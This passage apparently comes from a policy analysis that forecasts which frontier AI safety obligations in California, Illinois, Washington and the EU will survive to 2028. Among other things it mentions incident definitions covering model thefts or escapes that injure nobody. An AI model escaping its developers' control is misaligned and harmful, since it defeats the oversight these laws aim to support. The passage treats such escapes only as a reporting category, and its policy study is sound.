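The table's six columns represent far fewer than six independent cases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using "the same core regulatory template", so a cut that Californians negotiated in 2025 can appear in three columns without having been renegotiated. The table may cover only three fairly separate negotiations: one over the states' shared text, one in Brussels and one in Washington.

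Lobbying is mostly hidden. Trade associations' letters are public, but their conversations with governors' staff are not, so a change that looks like a concession to a company may have come from an official worried about the budget.

Official summaries can be wrong about what a bill contains. In September 2025 the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses quoted SB 53's author as saying that developers would report incidents to the attorney general, who could also change which companies the law covered. Legislators had already removed both provisions.

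Surviving for one year is also much weaker evidence than surviving for ninety. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said it was too early to assess in detail how SB 53, the EU's rules and South Korea's new AI law would affect companies' practices. Of the three, only SB 53 has since been in force with penalties for most of a year.

### Prospects to the end of 2028

By the end of 2028, the new Congress will have had almost two years to act, and Trump will still be president. The percentages here are judgments rather than calculations, and they estimate only whether a duty will be in force, not how many models it will cover. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing, the laws may survive but fail to cover many important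 models.

Incident reporting is the obligation most likely to survive. There is about a 95 percent chance that at least one state or the federal government will still require it, and perhaps a 75 percent chance that one of them will have adopted a broader definition that covers thefts or escapes that injure nobody. California's agencies and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want more incidents reported, and OpenAI accepted in its own request to California that the current rules are too weak. Reporting is often weak elsewhere too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 percent of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A federal law that kept the narrow definition and overrode the states would cut the chance of a broader one to about a third.

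The duty to publish a safety framework is nearly as secure, with about a 90 percent chance of surviving, and the duty to follow the framework has an 85 percent chance. The main threat is a federal law that overrides state laws before any federal duty takes effect, as the July version of FRONTIER would. A December 2025 executive order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting standard that would displace state laws, although it is unclear whether the commission has that power. A court might also object to frameworks because they contain predictions, which the Ninth Circuit disliked in climate-risk reports.

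Developers are more likely to keep their frameworks and promise less in them than to abandon them. The first fine for breaking a specific promise would encourage them to promise less, unless a regulator had already set a minimum level of detail.

The requirement to summarize evaluation results also has about a 90 percent chance of lasting. There is perhaps a 40 percent chance that some US jurisdiction will require developers to publish how long outside evaluators had access to a model and what the developer let them say. This would burden companies little, and the European Commission has already privately asked some of them about evaluators' access. The chance would rise to about 60 percent if a model did serious harm after its developer had published a reassuring summary.

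The requirement to file confidential reports on internal deployment has about an 80 percent chance of remaining law in at least one state or at the federal level. The reports take little work to write, and the break-ins of 2026 began during testing, before the models were released to the public. Mandatory public disclosure, even of anonymous totals, is much less likely, at about 25 percent. Legislators would probably demand more if an internal model seriously harmed outsiders, but they might abolish the reports if a state office leaked a developer's plans.

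There is about a 70 percent chance that some US law will require independent audits at the end of 2028. Illinois has already enacted such a law, and Congress is considering others. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent verification organizations are feasible.

The White House accord may matter more than any of these. If its signatories hire auditors by December 31, as they promised, and the auditors do real work, audits will become existing practice and it will be hard to argue that nobody can do them. If the companies miss the deadline or hire auditors who check very little, the chance falls to about half. A federal override without an audit requirement would end the Illinois audits.

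The EU's requirement to publish training-data summaries has about a 95 percent chance of surviving. California's AB 2013 has perhaps a 65 percent chance, because Congress could override it even if xAI loses in court. Developers will probably keep publishing vague summaries under both laws. There is only about a 40 percent chance that one of the largest developers will publish the list of scraped websites that the EU template requires. A Commission fine over a missing list would quickly raise that chance.

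Copyright holders might also force developers to disclose more about their training data under California's AB 2013. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds no clear way to enforce the law, but identifies private lawsuits under the state's Unfair Competition Law as a possible route. One successful suit would make it much riskier for developers to publish vague summaries of their data.

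Mandatory notice of training runs has about a 90 percent chance of remaining law in the EU, but only a 20 percent chance of becoming law in the United States. The US chance is low because companies regard their training plans as especially sensitive, and a compute threshold would miss many important runs. It might double if officials discovered a dangerous model only after its training had finished and could show that earlier notice would have helped.

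Mandatory government testing before release is the obligation least likely to be adopted, with about a 15 percent chance in the United States, although voluntary testing will very likely continue. Congress would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Trump's officials can already pressure developers informally, so they have little reason to accept a fixed procedure that would also bind them. A deadly attack carried out with a newly released model could overcome that resistance within months, as the Firestone tire deaths overcame resistance to requiring reports of car defects.
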